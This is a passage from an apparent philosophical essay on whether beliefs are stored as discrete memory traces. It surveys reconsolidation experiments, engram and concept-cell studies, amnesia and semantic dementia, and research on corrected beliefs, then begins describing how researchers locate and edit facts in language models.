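Old memories seem harder to change than new ones, though those of Nader's rats were still vulnerable after two weeks. A University of Basel study described in Lab Manager offers a reason. The mouse hippocampus appears to make several copies of a memory, in groups of neurons that formed at different stages of development. The copy in the late-born neurons is strong at first, fades with time and is open to change. Much later, the animal relies on the copy in the early-born neurons to recall the event, and that copy is harder to change.

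The strength of a memory also matters. Sierra and colleagues note that intensive training in rats often produces fear memories that the usual treatments cannot weaken. In a less directly relevant study from the University of Oxford, mice that had spent days learning where to find fatty food later failed to tell new objects from old ones. Their strong memory interfered with new learning, but the researchers did not test whether recall could change it.

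To change a memory, recall may also have to involve a surprise, which psychologists call prediction error. A rat learns that the tone can be harmless when no shock follows it, but learns nothing from a reminder that goes exactly as expected. *PTSD as a memory disorder* treats this surprise as necessary for propranolol to work. Propranolol is a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline, and researchers have given it to people after recall. But if the rat hears the tone repeatedly without a shock, it instead forms a new memory that the tone is safe, which competes with the old fear in a process called extinction.

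Each of these limits is plausible, but together they make the theory hard to test. Whenever an experiment fails, someone can say that the memory was too old or too strong, or that the reminder was too long or not surprising enough. Researchers can check whether an animal's memory became unstable by looking for protein breakdown in the tissue, but they cannot do this in a living person.

These limits also reduce how much reconsolidation could matter for belief. Most standing beliefs are old and well rehearsed, and recalling them brings no surprise. Even if Nader's account is entirely true of people, thinking about kangaroos will usually leave a person's belief about them unchanged.

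### Whether the treatment erases the memory

A rat that has stopped freezing may have lost the fear memory or may just be unable to retrieve it. Psychologists argued about this in the 1970s, because some animals recovered memories that a seizure had seemed to erase. Schneider, Tyler and Jinich (1974), in *Recovery From Retrograde Amnesia*, traced such recoveries to the tests. Their rats recovered the memory after repeated tests, but not when the researchers limited what the rats could learn from the tests, for instance by changing the look of the apparatus, so the tests had probably taught the rats the fear again.

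A comparison with extinction also suggests that the original memory itself changes. Extinguished fears tend to return with time or after an unexpected shock. *Memory retrieval, reconsolidation, and extinction* reports that fears did not return in either case when animals received anisomycin after recall.

The Toyama experiment suggests otherwise, because light still made mice freeze after anisomycin alone had weakened their fear. So the drug in the best-known reconsolidation experiment may have left much of the trace in place. The fear does not return by itself, but that is weak evidence against a surviving trace, since Ryan's amnesic mice also failed repeated tests and still froze under light.

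To show that recall rewrites a memory, researchers have to find a memory that is changed after recall, not merely weakened, blocked or erased. In *Enhancement of fear memory by retrieval through reconsolidation*, Fukushima, Zhang and colleagues (2014) found that mice avoided a place more strongly after recalling that they had learned to avoid it, and that this required both protein breakdown and new gene activity. Sierra and colleagues cite animal experiments in which new information, including pleasant associations, became part of an existing fear memory. These results come closer to showing rewriting, though a mouse's behaviour reveals little about exactly what it remembers.

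### Failed replications in rats and people

A Belgian group published seven experiments in 2021 in which rats recalled a fear of a tone and then received a drug that should have weakened it. Four experiments used propranolol, two used rapamycin, and one tested two drugs that block protein production, anisomycin and cycloheximide. None of the drugs reduced the fear. However, the researchers injected them into the body, whereas Nader had injected into the amygdala.

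Elahi, Hong and Ploski (2020), in *Electroconvulsive Shock Does Not Impair the Reconsolidation*, returned to the 1968 method. They gave rats a seizure immediately, 30 minutes or an hour after the rats recalled their fear of a tone or a box. The rats stayed afraid, even when the researchers copied the original more closely by playing the tone for only a few seconds and causing the seizure as it ended. Two differences remained: Misanin's group measured drinking rather than freezing, and gave the seizure inside the training box. But the 1968 result has now failed one direct replication and one close one, so it is weak evidence. Elahi and colleagues do not doubt reconsolidation itself. Their laboratory has consistently disrupted it by infusing anisomycin into the brain, but not by giving drugs to the whole body.

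The evidence in people is weaker. In 2010 Daniela Schiller and colleagues taught volunteers that a coloured square sometimes came with a mild shock. The next day they showed the volunteers the square many times without a shock. Some volunteers also saw it once as a reminder, about ten minutes before this session. On the third day fear returned only in those who had not had the reminder, suggesting that the reminder may have allowed the original memory to be updated with the information that the square was safe. The method attracted great interest from therapists because it needs no drug.

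Anastasia Chalkia and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020, following a preregistered plan, and found that fear returned with or without the reminder. They also reanalysed the original data and concluded that the result had depended on which participants the original researchers left out. This seriously weakens the best-known demonstration in people, but not the evidence from experiments that infused drugs into rats.

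Evidence that recalling a memory can alter it is little stronger for events than for learned fears. In Schwabe and Wolf (2009), *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories*, participants recalled experiences from their own past and immediately memorised a story. This impaired their memory of the neutral experiences, but not the emotional ones, when they were tested a week later. Learning the story without recalling anything first had no such effect. Van Schie, van Veen and colleagues (2017), in *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, tried and failed to reproduce a related finding with 96 participants in four groups. One group recalled pictures they had seen a week earlier and then learned new ones, and the others served as comparisons.

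Clinical trials have also been disappointing. Sierra and colleagues report that propranolol given around the time of recall worked well in healthy volunteers but produced mixed results in patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. They think a fear memory spread over many regions can still be expressed through other routes when a drug disrupts one of them. That may be right, but a simpler possibility is that the effect in people is small or unreliable.

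By 2026 few neuroscientists doubted that blocking protein production in the right region just after recall can weaken some memories in rodents. Researchers still disagree about whether this removes the trace and whether anything similar happens in people. The theory is incomplete even for animals. *How Fear Memory is Updated* reports that some researchers think reconsolidation and extinction compete, so that each recall leads to only one of them, while others think both can follow the same recall. Another proposal is that reminders of intermediate length trigger neither.

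### Losing only the recalled memory

To judge whether memories are stored discretely, researchers need to know what happens to the ones an animal did not recall. In 2007 LeDoux's laboratory reported an experiment with rats that feared two sounds. The researchers infused the lateral amygdala with a drug that blocks a signalling pathway needed for reconsolidation, and played one of the sounds. Afterwards the rats were less afraid of that sound and just as afraid of the other.

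The researchers also recorded how strongly the amygdala responded to each sound. Recalling a fear strengthened the response to its own sound only, and where the drug had reduced the fear, this response was weaker too. Both fears were present during these recordings. The results give some support to the idea that one memory can be active while another is not, for which the Toyama experiment offered little evidence. They do not prove this, because a memory might contribute to recall without becoming unstable.

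Another experiment from the same laboratory shows that the selectivity depends on how the animals learned. Rats heard a tone and saw a light together four times, each time ending in a shock. The next day the researchers showed them the light alone and infused anisomycin into the amygdala. The rats lost some of their fear of the tone too, although they had not heard it again. The parts of a memory that can change independently seem to be the units in which the animal learned it, and these need not match what an observer would list as single beliefs. This is compatible with the common-sense view, which already allows related beliefs to come and go in small clusters.

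The closest human counterpart is an experiment that Marijn Kroes and colleagues in the Netherlands published in 2013. About 40 patients with severe depression, most of whom were about to have electroconvulsive therapy, watched two upsetting slide shows, one about a woman being kidnapped at knifepoint and the other about a boy being hit by a car. A week later, the researchers showed the patients the beginning of one story to make them recall it. Some patients then received the therapy, which causes a seizure under general anaesthetic.

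National Geographic reports scores on a test with four possible answers to each question. Someone who guesses every time will get about 25 percent right, which makes the scores closer together than the shares of answers people actually know. A person who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average, so one can estimate *k* from the score.

| | Story they recalled | Other story |
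|---|---|---|
| With therapy, score | 25% | 35% |
| With therapy, estimated share known | 0% | 13% |
| Without therapy, score | About 50% | 40% |
| Without therapy, estimated share known | 33% | 20% |

The patients who had the therapy seem to have known nothing about the story they had just recalled, whereas the reminder helped patients who had no therapy. A third group had the therapy but took the test soon afterwards and remembered both stories equally well (Medical Xpress, 2013). The loss therefore took time to develop, as it had in Nader's rats.

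The result is striking, but the study was small. The patients also knew somewhat less about the story they had not recalled than the untreated group did, so the loss may not have been perfectly selective. National Geographic mentions that the anaesthetic might explain part of the effect, though the researchers thought this unlikely. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre wanted an independent replication. The closest to one was a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of Emotional Memory Reactivation vs Control Memory Reactivation Before Electroconvulsive Therapy*, in which patients recalled distressing personal memories before each treatment. Their depression improved no more than that of patients who recalled something else. But the trial measured depression, not memory, and the memories were probably decades old.

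If the Dutch result is sound, it is unusually relevant to belief. Researchers cannot aim a seizure at the memory of a story about a car accident, and the current affected both memories alike, so recalling one of them must have singled it out. In the experiments with labelled cells, researchers singled out the memory themselves, using viruses and light.

An eliminativist might answer that recall could select one memory even in a fully superposed store. The four-unit network shows when this is possible. Suppose it has stored *a* and *b* in the same sixteen weights and has just recalled *b*. If recall made every connection between active units unstable and a drug then reset those connections to zero, both patterns would be lost, because all four units are active and every weight helps store both patterns. But if each weight lost only what *b* had contributed to it, *a* would survive.

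A drug that blocks protein production is probably more like the crude reset than the exact subtraction. So when the drug removes one fear and spares another, the most likely explanation is that the two fears depended on largely different synapses, as they did in Toyama. That counts against premise 3 for those memories. If the brain instead performs something like the subtraction, premise 2 is false. Either way, one premise of the parity argument fails for the memories in these experiments, most of which were recent and easy to tell apart.

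### Protecting old memories while adding new ones

A brain that changes its memories also has to keep them from damaging one another. Europa Press' *Descubren cómo el cerebro equilibra la flexibilidad y la estabilidad* (2026) describes a Spanish study, *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability* by Pérez-Montoyo, Caramés and colleagues (2026), as a finding about how the brain first forms a memory. The study is not about reconsolidation. Euronews' *Scientists uncover how the brain adds new information to an existing memory* (October 2026) less accurately presented it as an explanation of how a brain that changes its memories prevents this damage.

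Inhibitory neurons in the dentate gyrus keep most of the cells around them silent. The researchers gave mice a drug that made these neurons either less or more active, and let the mice explore a box with two identical objects. A day later they moved one object. Mice like novelty, so a mouse that remembers the old arrangement will spend more time with the moved object.

Mice with less inhibition during the first visit noticed a shift of 10 centimetres, which the same mice missed without the drug. Mice with more inhibition missed a shift of 15 centimetres but noticed one of 20, so they had still formed a memory, though a less precise one. The drug made no difference when given just after the first visit or just before the test, so the study cannot show that recall opens a memory to new information.

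In a computer model of the circuit, however, memories formed with little inhibition changed more when the researchers added random disturbances to the connections. With little inhibition, the model also confused familiar patterns with new ones once it had learned many patterns. The researchers tested this by having mice remember objects in four different boxes, with seven mice in each group. The mice with reduced inhibition, which had been best at noticing small changes in one box, now did worse than untreated mice.

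Andonovski counts memories as discrete if the memory system can tell them apart. These mice show that telling memories apart and preventing them from damaging one another are different abilities, and that a brain may have to lose some of one to gain more of the other. Functional discreteness also requires the second ability, since Henry must be able to learn or forget one thing without damaging the rest. How well a brain meets that requirement may therefore vary with how much it is trying to remember and with its state during learning.

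### Whether a belief survives changes to its trace

Premise 1 of the parity argument is that a standing belief requires a lasting state. If recall can rewrite a memory, an eliminativist may say that nothing in the brain lasts in the required way.

Whether a memory survives being recalled depends on what has to last. Reconsolidation replaces proteins at the synapse, in broadly the way that many programs save an edited document by writing a complete new copy to the disk and deleting the old one. The user still has the document, because the new copy came from the old one. The memory also doesn't go missing partway through, since Nader's rats still froze four hours after the drug. If a belief's content is unchanged after recall, the belief has survived by any ordinary standard, even if its molecules have been replaced.

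Changing the content of a belief replaces it with a different belief, whereas a document can survive almost any amount of editing. If Henry moves his keys from the refrigerator to a drawer, he stops believing that they are in the refrigerator and starts believing that they are in the drawer. He may keep the same mental file on the keys, perhaps even in the same cells, but the old belief is gone. A memory trace can therefore last longer than the beliefs it supports. This fits the common-sense view of belief, since it is what happens when people change their minds.

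Small changes over many recalls are harder to classify. Suppose a woman often thinks about her grandmother's kitchen, and over thirty years the tiles in her memory turn from blue to green. She once believed they were blue and now believes they were green, but it may be impossible to name the recall at which one belief replaced the other. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that a stored belief is always either present or absent, but it is no reason to deny that she held the first belief then and holds the second now.

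Recall might also add a record without altering the old one. Multiple trace theory, as Sierra and colleagues describe it, holds that each act of remembering creates another trace in the hippocampus. The Basel study found that several copies of the memory of one event exist from the start. If only some of the copies change, an animal could hold the old and new versions together, which may be one reason corrected mistakes come back. A belief would then have no single trace, although the brain might still be able to change each copy separately.

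The comparison with an edited document relies on a chain of causes from the old version to the new one, as does Andonovski's account of what makes an engram the same engram over time. An eliminativist can object that a superposed store has only one such chain, because the whole network on Monday produces the whole network on Tuesday, and no part of that history belongs to the belief about the keys. This objection is hard to answer for Network A, but it fails for the rats that feared two sounds, because the researchers interrupted the history of one fear without interrupting the other's.

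## Whether findings about engrams apply to human beliefs

Engram experiments show that mice can lose some memories and keep others. This finding applies to a belief such as "Paris is in France" only if the human brain stores long-known facts in much the same way as a mouse's brain stores a recent fright. A mouse shows its fear of a box by freezing, but a woman who believes that Paris is in France can book the right train, work out that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and spot a mistake on a map. She has probably believed it since childhood, whereas most engram experiments test memories that are days or weeks old.

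Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe how such a belief begins. A teacher points to a map and says that Paris is the capital of France. At first the pupil also remembers the classroom and the teacher's voice, but years later she remembers only the fact. By then the memory may have moved to the cortex. According to West (2025), in *Genetic Mechanisms of Experience-Dependent Neuronal Plasticity*, people need the hippocampus to take in an episode, but the cortex later stores such memories diffusely, so damage in one place does not easily erase them. Experiments on the mouse hippocampus are therefore better evidence about how people remember the lesson than about how they store the fact they learned from it.

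### Fast and slow learning

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained in 1995 why a brain might need two kinds of memory. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus immediately stores each new experience in a small set of cells that overlaps little with the sets for other experiences. The cortex learns slowly from many experiences and uses overlapping patterns, so learning about one dog affects what a person expects of the next. The hippocampus replays recent experiences, especially during sleep, and the cortex gradually learns what they have in common.

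The theory began with a weakness of networks like Network A. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* gives the example of a network that has learned a large spoken vocabulary and cannot quickly learn one more word, because training on that word alone changes weights that other words depend on. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier learning catastrophic interference. McClelland and colleagues produced it by training a network on plants and animals, then on the penguin, a bird that swims but cannot fly. Training on the penguin alone was quick but damaged what the network had learned about other animals. Mixing the penguin with the old examples took longer but did little damage.

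A network with three inputs, for "bird", "robin" and "penguin", shows why. A robin switches on the "bird" and "robin" inputs, and a penguin switches on the "bird" and "penguin" inputs. The output should be 1 if the bird flies and −1 if it does not. All the weights start at zero. In each lesson, the computer changes the weights of the two active inputs equally, by just enough to make the output correct.

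| After this lesson | Weights (bird, robin, penguin) | Answer for robin | Answer for penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penguin | −0.25, 0.5, −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Robin again | 0.125, 0.875, −0.75 | 1 | −0.625 |
| Many more, alternating | 0, 1, −1 | 1 | −1 |

One lesson about penguins nearly ruins the network's answer for robins, because both birds use the "bird" weight. Alternating the lessons corrects this. The shared input also means that after one lesson about robins, the network predicts that other birds fly, which is wrong for penguins but right for most birds. If the birds shared no input, the lessons would not interfere with each other, but the network would have no basis for predicting whether a new bird could fly.

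Henry's belief that his keys are in the refrigerator needs the first kind of memory, because he has to learn it in one go and it should not change what he expects of keys in general. *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function* makes the same point about someone who learns something new about their own dog and would not want to link it to all dogs. The belief that dogs have fur needs the second kind, since much of its value comes from its connections to what a person knows about cats, mammals and shedding.

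If the theory is right, premise 3 of the parity argument, that human long-term memory has distributed, superposed storage, may be true of the memory about dogs' fur but not the one about Henry's keys. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to defend beliefs with engram experiments, because the examples philosophers prefer, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials, are like the one about dogs' fur. But the small network also counts against premise 2, that such a store has no functionally discrete states. After enough alternating lessons, the network has learned the fact about penguins and kept the fact about robins, although both still use the "bird" input. An overlapping store can therefore gain a single item if it learns slowly and keeps rehearsing the old ones.

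The division of labour between the hippocampus and the cortex is probably less neat than this. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (2026) points out that people often learn general regularities within minutes, which is too fast for a slow-learning cortex, and that the hippocampus seems to help.

### People who learn facts but forget events

If the theory is right that the cortex holds old facts, people with damage to the hippocampus should still know them. The best-known patient, H.M., lost the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain in an operation for epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories of events, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that he did about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge. He knew that he had once had a birthday party but not where it was or who came. Another patient, K.C., lost nearly all of his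 hippocampus in a motorcycle accident in 1981. He could not relive any event from his life, but according to *Memory as Social Glue*, he still knew most of the facts he had known before the accident.

New facts are a harder test for the theory, which holds that the hippocampus helps people learn them. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged at birth or in childhood. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* gives their hippocampal volume as 43 to 61 percent of the normal average. They remembered very little of what happened to them, but they had learned to read and acquired normal general knowledge. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, call this a conundrum because the patients had drawn general knowledge from events they could not remember.

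One such patient, Jon, has lost about half the volume of his hippocampus on each side. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* reports that he has an IQ of 114 and a normal vocabulary, but has trouble finding his way and tends to forget where belongings are kept. Jon would probably do well on questions about kangaroos and badly on questions about Henry's keys, as the theory predicts.

Adults who lose more tissue do worse. In 2005 Peter Bayley and Larry Squire tested two men whose illness had destroyed almost all of the hippocampus and the cortex around it. The men had learned almost no new facts since they fell ill. Jon may do better because the cortex around his hippocampus is intact, or because his brain adapted while he was young. He also has some hippocampus left, although a loss of about 40 percent of its volume may mean that few working neurons remain. *Slowly learned but not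 forgotten* (2025) describes another person with amnesia since childhood, who learned new things slowly but retained them.

These cases are good evidence that a person can know a fact without the kind of hippocampal engram that researchers label in mice. They are weaker evidence about how the cortex stores facts, because knowledge could survive the loss of the hippocampus whether the cortex stored each fact separately or mixed them together.

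### Neurons that respond to a person or place

Nobody labels engram cells in people, but surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of patients with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures begin. Fine wires at the tips can record single neurons while the patient looks at pictures or tells a story. Researchers usually count "units", because the signal from a wire may come from one neuron or from a few that researchers cannot tell apart.

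Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005) recorded 993 units in this way for *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to very different pictures of the same person, place or thing. One neuron fired for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all for other famous faces. Researchers later found neurons that also respond to a person's written or spoken name. Researchers call them concept cells.

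A concept cell need not stand for one concept only. Patients see perhaps a hundred pictures, and a cell might respond to many things that nobody shows them. A neuron that responded to Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who acted with her in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another responded both to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, recorded 3,581 neurons from 19 patients and concluded that many apparent concept cells respond to visual features that several faces share, not to a particular person. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and accepted weak responses. They add that the neurons responded after about 438 milliseconds, too late for the first stages of vision. Quian Quiroga has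 a stake in the dispute because he helped discover concept cells, but shared facial features can't easily explain why a neuron responds to a written name. Some neurons may respond to shared features while others respond to particular people.

Concept cells seem to represent the elements of a memory rather than the memory itself. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, tracked 1,415 units in 17 patients overnight. They first found pictures that made a unit respond, then used up to 12 of them to make a short story for each patient to learn. Eighty-six of the units were concept cells that each responded to one picture and to the matching written name. These cells already responded this way before the patients saw the story.

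When the patients recalled the story, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the seconds before the right picture appeared, so recall alone could activate them. The cells also became active together during deep sleep, but they did not fire in the order of the story. The patients still remembered that order almost perfectly, so something other than the cells' firing order during sleep must have preserved it.

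### Neurons for a single episode

Indexing theory suggests that the human hippocampus gives each episode its own cells. If so, some neurons should respond to a whole episode and not to the people or things in it. Kolibius, Roux and colleagues tested this prediction in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* (2023). Patients saw a picture of an animal with two other pictures, such as a face and a place, and made up a vivid story linking them. Later they saw the animal again and tried to recall the other two.

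The researchers counted a neuron as episode-specific if it fired unusually strongly both when a patient learned a particular story and when the patient recalled it. They left out neurons that seemed to respond to the animal itself. In 16 patients, 136 of 585 hippocampal neurons met this standard, 117 of them for only one story. In a second experiment with 14 patients, 38 of 216 neurons met it, even after the researchers showed the pictures repeatedly to identify and exclude concept cells. Both numbers were well above chance. These proportions do not show how many neurons a real memory uses, because the more stories a patient learned, the more chances each neuron had to qualify.

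Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, found almost the opposite. Their nine patients learned four stories, two about each of two people or places. Of 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala, 33 responded to one of the two people or places, and only one of those 33 responded differently between the two stories about it. From the firing, a computer program correctly identified the person or place in a story 84 percent of the time. It correctly distinguished between the two stories about the same person or place only 46 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

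Arruda and Quian Quiroga, who both favour concept cells, think the earlier result is doubtful. Each patient learned and recalled each story once, so a neuron might fire both times only because the same idea came to mind. Kolibius and colleagues found no significant number of such neurons for stories that patients forgot, but the difference between remembered and forgotten stories disappeared when they accounted for how few were forgotten, which also weakens the link with memory. In Rey's experiment, patients went through the same four stories 10 to 15 times. By the end they may have known the stories more as facts than as events, so this was not a fair test of memory for something that happens once.

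Two other recent studies fall between these. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients who compared pictures by questions such as "Bigger?" or "Older?". Firing depended on the picture in 597 neurons and on the question in 200, with only 73 in both groups. Only 50 responded to a particular combination of picture and question. Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, looked for neurons that responded strongly to one picture a patient had seen before and not to others. They found signs of them among 736 hippocampal neurons, but the overall effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). It disappeared when they removed the strongest 0.25 percent of responses, so recordings from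 a few wires could easily miss it.

The human hippocampus appears to reuse neurons across memories more than the mouse dentate gyrus does, where exploring two different boxes activates largely different cells. This makes it less likely that human memories are stored in separate cells. It is still unclear whether the memories share connections, and nobody has silenced one memory's neurons in a person to see what else would be lost.

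### From a concept to a proposition

Even a cell that responded only to Paris would not be a stored belief about Paris. It would fire when the woman believed that Paris is in France, when she wondered whether it was raining there, and when she denied that Paris is in Spain. A belief includes a claim about its subject that can be true or false. Arruda and Quian Quiroga similarly argue that concept cells for Aniston act as pointers to knowledge in the cortex and do not themselves carry the information that she is an actress or a woman.

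Adding a cell for France doesn't solve the problem, because the two cells firing together would not distinguish "Paris is in France" from "France is in Paris". The brain must also represent the relation and the role of each thing in it, and it must treat the result as true rather than as a guess or a joke. Bausch and colleagues found neurons for questions that worked alongside the neurons for pictures, which might be a hint of how the brain combines a thing with something to be judged about it. But a question sets a task, so a neuron for "Bigger?" does not record that anything is bigger.

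A belief may depend more on the links between concepts than on the cells that represent them. In a 2015 experiment that Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe, patients learned to associate unrelated pictures, such as a person and a place. Neurons that had responded to one picture quickly began to respond to the other. Henry might form a similar link between neurons for his keys and neurons for his refrigerator. He could then lose the link and still know what both things are, much as mice in Toyama lost one fear and kept another that used many of the same neurons. A belief could plausibly be functionally discrete in this way without having its own cells, but so far the recordings show only that links form, not that people can lose them one at a time.

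Meaning may not depend on single cells. *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension*, a talk abstract from the University of Oxford, describes recordings from hundreds of neurons in the human hippocampus while people listened to stories. Groups of neurons responded differently depending on each word's meaning. A researcher looking for one neuron per word would miss such a code.

### How knowledge fades in semantic dementia

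Semantic dementia is nearly the reverse of Jon's condition. It slowly destroys general knowledge but largely spares grammar, fluent speech and memory for events. The damage is worst in the anterior temporal lobe, at the front of the brain region beside the temples. Many researchers think this area combines information from the rest of the cortex, such as how an apple looks and how one holds it, into a single concept. When a magnetic field briefly disrupts this area in healthy volunteers, they also do worse on tasks that depend on meaning, but not on other tasks.

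Patients with semantic dementia rarely lose just a single fact. Starting in the 1990s, John Hodges, Karalyn Patterson and others followed patients as they named the same pictures year after year. A patient might call a zebra a horse at first, and later only an animal. Patients tend to lose the features that distinguish one animal from another before they lose the features most animals share. When Sasha Bozeat and colleagues asked patients to draw familiar things, some drew a duck with four legs.

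An overlapping store would fail in this way, losing the exception first and applying the general rule in its place. Suppose the bird network learns about the penguin and ten birds that fly, each with its own input as well as the shared "bird" input. Alternating lessons give the "bird" input a weight of 0.75, each flying bird's own input 0.25, and the penguin's own input −1.75. If damage halves the weights of the individual inputs, the answer for a robin falls only from 1 to 0.875, but the answer for a penguin goes from −1 to −0.125, which is still correct but close to zero. If those weights disappear, every bird gets 0.75, and the network treats the penguin as a bird that flies.

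However, a store with separate records could produce the same mistakes. If a patient lost the record that ducks have two legs but kept the one that animals usually have four, she might infer that ducks have four. Disease could also destroy many separate records at once if the brain kept similar facts close together. So although an overlapping store would be expected to fade gradually, the gradual fading does not prove that healthy people store facts that way.

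Other patients lose access to a whole category of knowledge. In 1985 John Hart and colleagues described a man who, after a stroke, could name an abacus and a sphinx but not a peach or an orange. He could still pick out the fruit when he heard its name, so he had not lost the knowledge. This is Semon's distinction between an engram and its retrieval, but researchers cannot activate labelled cells with light in a patient to test which of the two has failed.

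### Whether the same facts fail every time

Psychologists have looked for a behavioral sign that an item has been lost from memory. From 1979, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice argued that if a patient fails on the same item every time, the item is lost, because a patient who only has trouble retrieving it should fail on some days and succeed on others.

Some agreement between two tests will occur by chance. If a patient answers 60 of 100 questions correctly on each of two days, and the results are unrelated, she should answer 36 correctly both times and 16 wrongly both times, so the results agree on 52 questions. If she had completely lost 40 facts and kept the other 60, the results would agree on all 100.

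But agreement can rise without any item being lost. Suppose 50 of the questions are easy for her, with a 90 percent chance of a correct answer each day, and 50 are hard, with a 30 percent chance. She still gets about 60 right each day, but the expected agreement is now 70 questions, even though she could answer any of them on any given day. Rare words and unfamiliar animals are harder for most patients, so researchers have to account for difficulty before they draw any conclusion.

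In 1993, Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza raised a deeper objection, arguing that no pattern of errors can reveal lost storage without a prior theory of how storage and access work. If the route to an intact memory were permanently blocked, recall would also fail every time. Defenders of the test can point to a 2006 comparison by Elizabeth Jefferies and Matthew Lambon Ralph. Patients with semantic dementia tended to fail on the same items even when the tasks were quite different, such as naming a picture and matching a word to it. Patients who had trouble with meaning after a stroke were less consistent when the tasks made different demands. These results fit a loss of knowledge in the first group and a problem with using it in the second.

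Even if consistency shows that knowledge has been lost, it does not show that each fact was stored separately. A damaged network gives the same wrong answers on every test because the same connections are missing each time. Better evidence for discrete storage would be a patient who permanently lost one fact but kept the facts most like it, and semantic dementia typically shows the opposite pattern.

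### Mrs T

In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich used a case of memory loss to ask what else a person needs in order to have a belief. Mrs T was a young woman when an assassin killed President McKinley in 1901, and she often talked about it. Her memory failed in old age. Near the end of her life, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but not what an assassination is, whether McKinley was alive or dead, or what death is.

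Most people hesitate to say that she still believed McKinley was assassinated. She had kept the sentence as a discrete item after losing almost everything connected with it. Her state was separate and lasting, but premise 1 also requires the right content, which her state lacked. Researchers could therefore find one lasting trace for each sentence a person can repeat and still not find beliefs.

Stich concluded that the content of a belief depends on its links with many others, and that as these links weaken there may be no definite point at which the belief is lost. His evidence is a description of one woman, not an experiment, and one could reply that she lost the concept of assassination first and the belief along with it. That would explain why she lost the belief, but anyone who gives this reply must still say how much a person has to know about assassination to have the concept, and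 common sense does not seem to provide a precise threshold.

Her case does not count against functional discreteness, since Ramsey and colleagues allowed that a belief may need others in the background.

### What a correction does to the old belief

When someone learns that a belief was wrong, the brain might overwrite it or store the correction beside it. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They read that a cupboard had held paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Most remembered the correction, but many of them still mentioned the paint or the gas when they had to explain details of the fire, such as the thick smoke. They did so less often if the reports gave another cause, such as arson.

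Something similar happens with childhood beliefs. In 2012, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel had students judge scientific statements as quickly as they could. The students were slower and less accurate with statements that contradict a child's view of the world, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun, than with ones that fit it, such as that the Moon goes round the Earth. They had known the right answer for years, but the older idea apparently still interfered.

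People can also return to an old mistake after learning the right answer. Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh tested this in 2011 with general-knowledge questions. Students answered each question, rated their confidence and then saw the right answer. They corrected most of their confident errors, but after a week some had forgotten the correction, and those students tended to give their old answer again. This suggests that learning the right answer had not erased the wrong one, although the students may have worked out the same wrong answer again.

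Together these results make it unlikely that a correction usually overwrites the earlier claim. People who change their minds seem to keep that claim and learn not to rely on it. The depressed patients did seem to lose a story after recalling it and having electroconvulsive therapy, but a seizure is a much harsher treatment than a correction.

A mistake that comes back shows that the old information survived, but not that it was stored separately. The old claim and the new one appear to be active at different times, which defenders of discrete beliefs might take as support. But a superposed store can behave the same way, as the four-unit network did when it recovered a pattern that a similar one had hidden.

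Information can remain in memory after a person has stopped believing it. Someone can remember that the report mentioned gas cylinders and know that the report was wrong. The readers of the warehouse story are puzzling because they kept using the claim after they had rejected it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that these readers held two contradictory beliefs in separate fragments. Schwitzgebel could say that they only partly believed the correction, because they would repeat it when asked but did not reason accordingly. Both descriptions fit the readers' answers. Choosing between them would require knowing whether the readers were relying on the old claim as true or merely repeating the first explanation that came to mind.

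## How language models compare with brains on the same tests

A language model is a much larger relative of Network A. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Anyone who has the model's weights can read and change them all. Researchers can therefore ask the same questions about models as about brains: whether they can locate a stored fact and change only that fact, whether the change carries through to its consequences, and whether the fact stays the same while the system uses it.

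### How researchers edit a fact

Most language models pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Many researchers think the feed-forward parts store most of a model's facts.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, an early method for changing a single fact. It starts with a search called causal tracing, which the philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains with the example of the Eiffel Tower:

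1. The researchers give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record its activations. The model continues with "Paris".
2. They run it again but scramble the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", and the model no longer gives "Paris".
3. They repeat the scrambled run many times, each time restoring the original activations in one place, and note where this brings back "Paris".

Restoring the last layer works, as expected so close to the output. Among the other layers, restoring a middle one is usually most effective.

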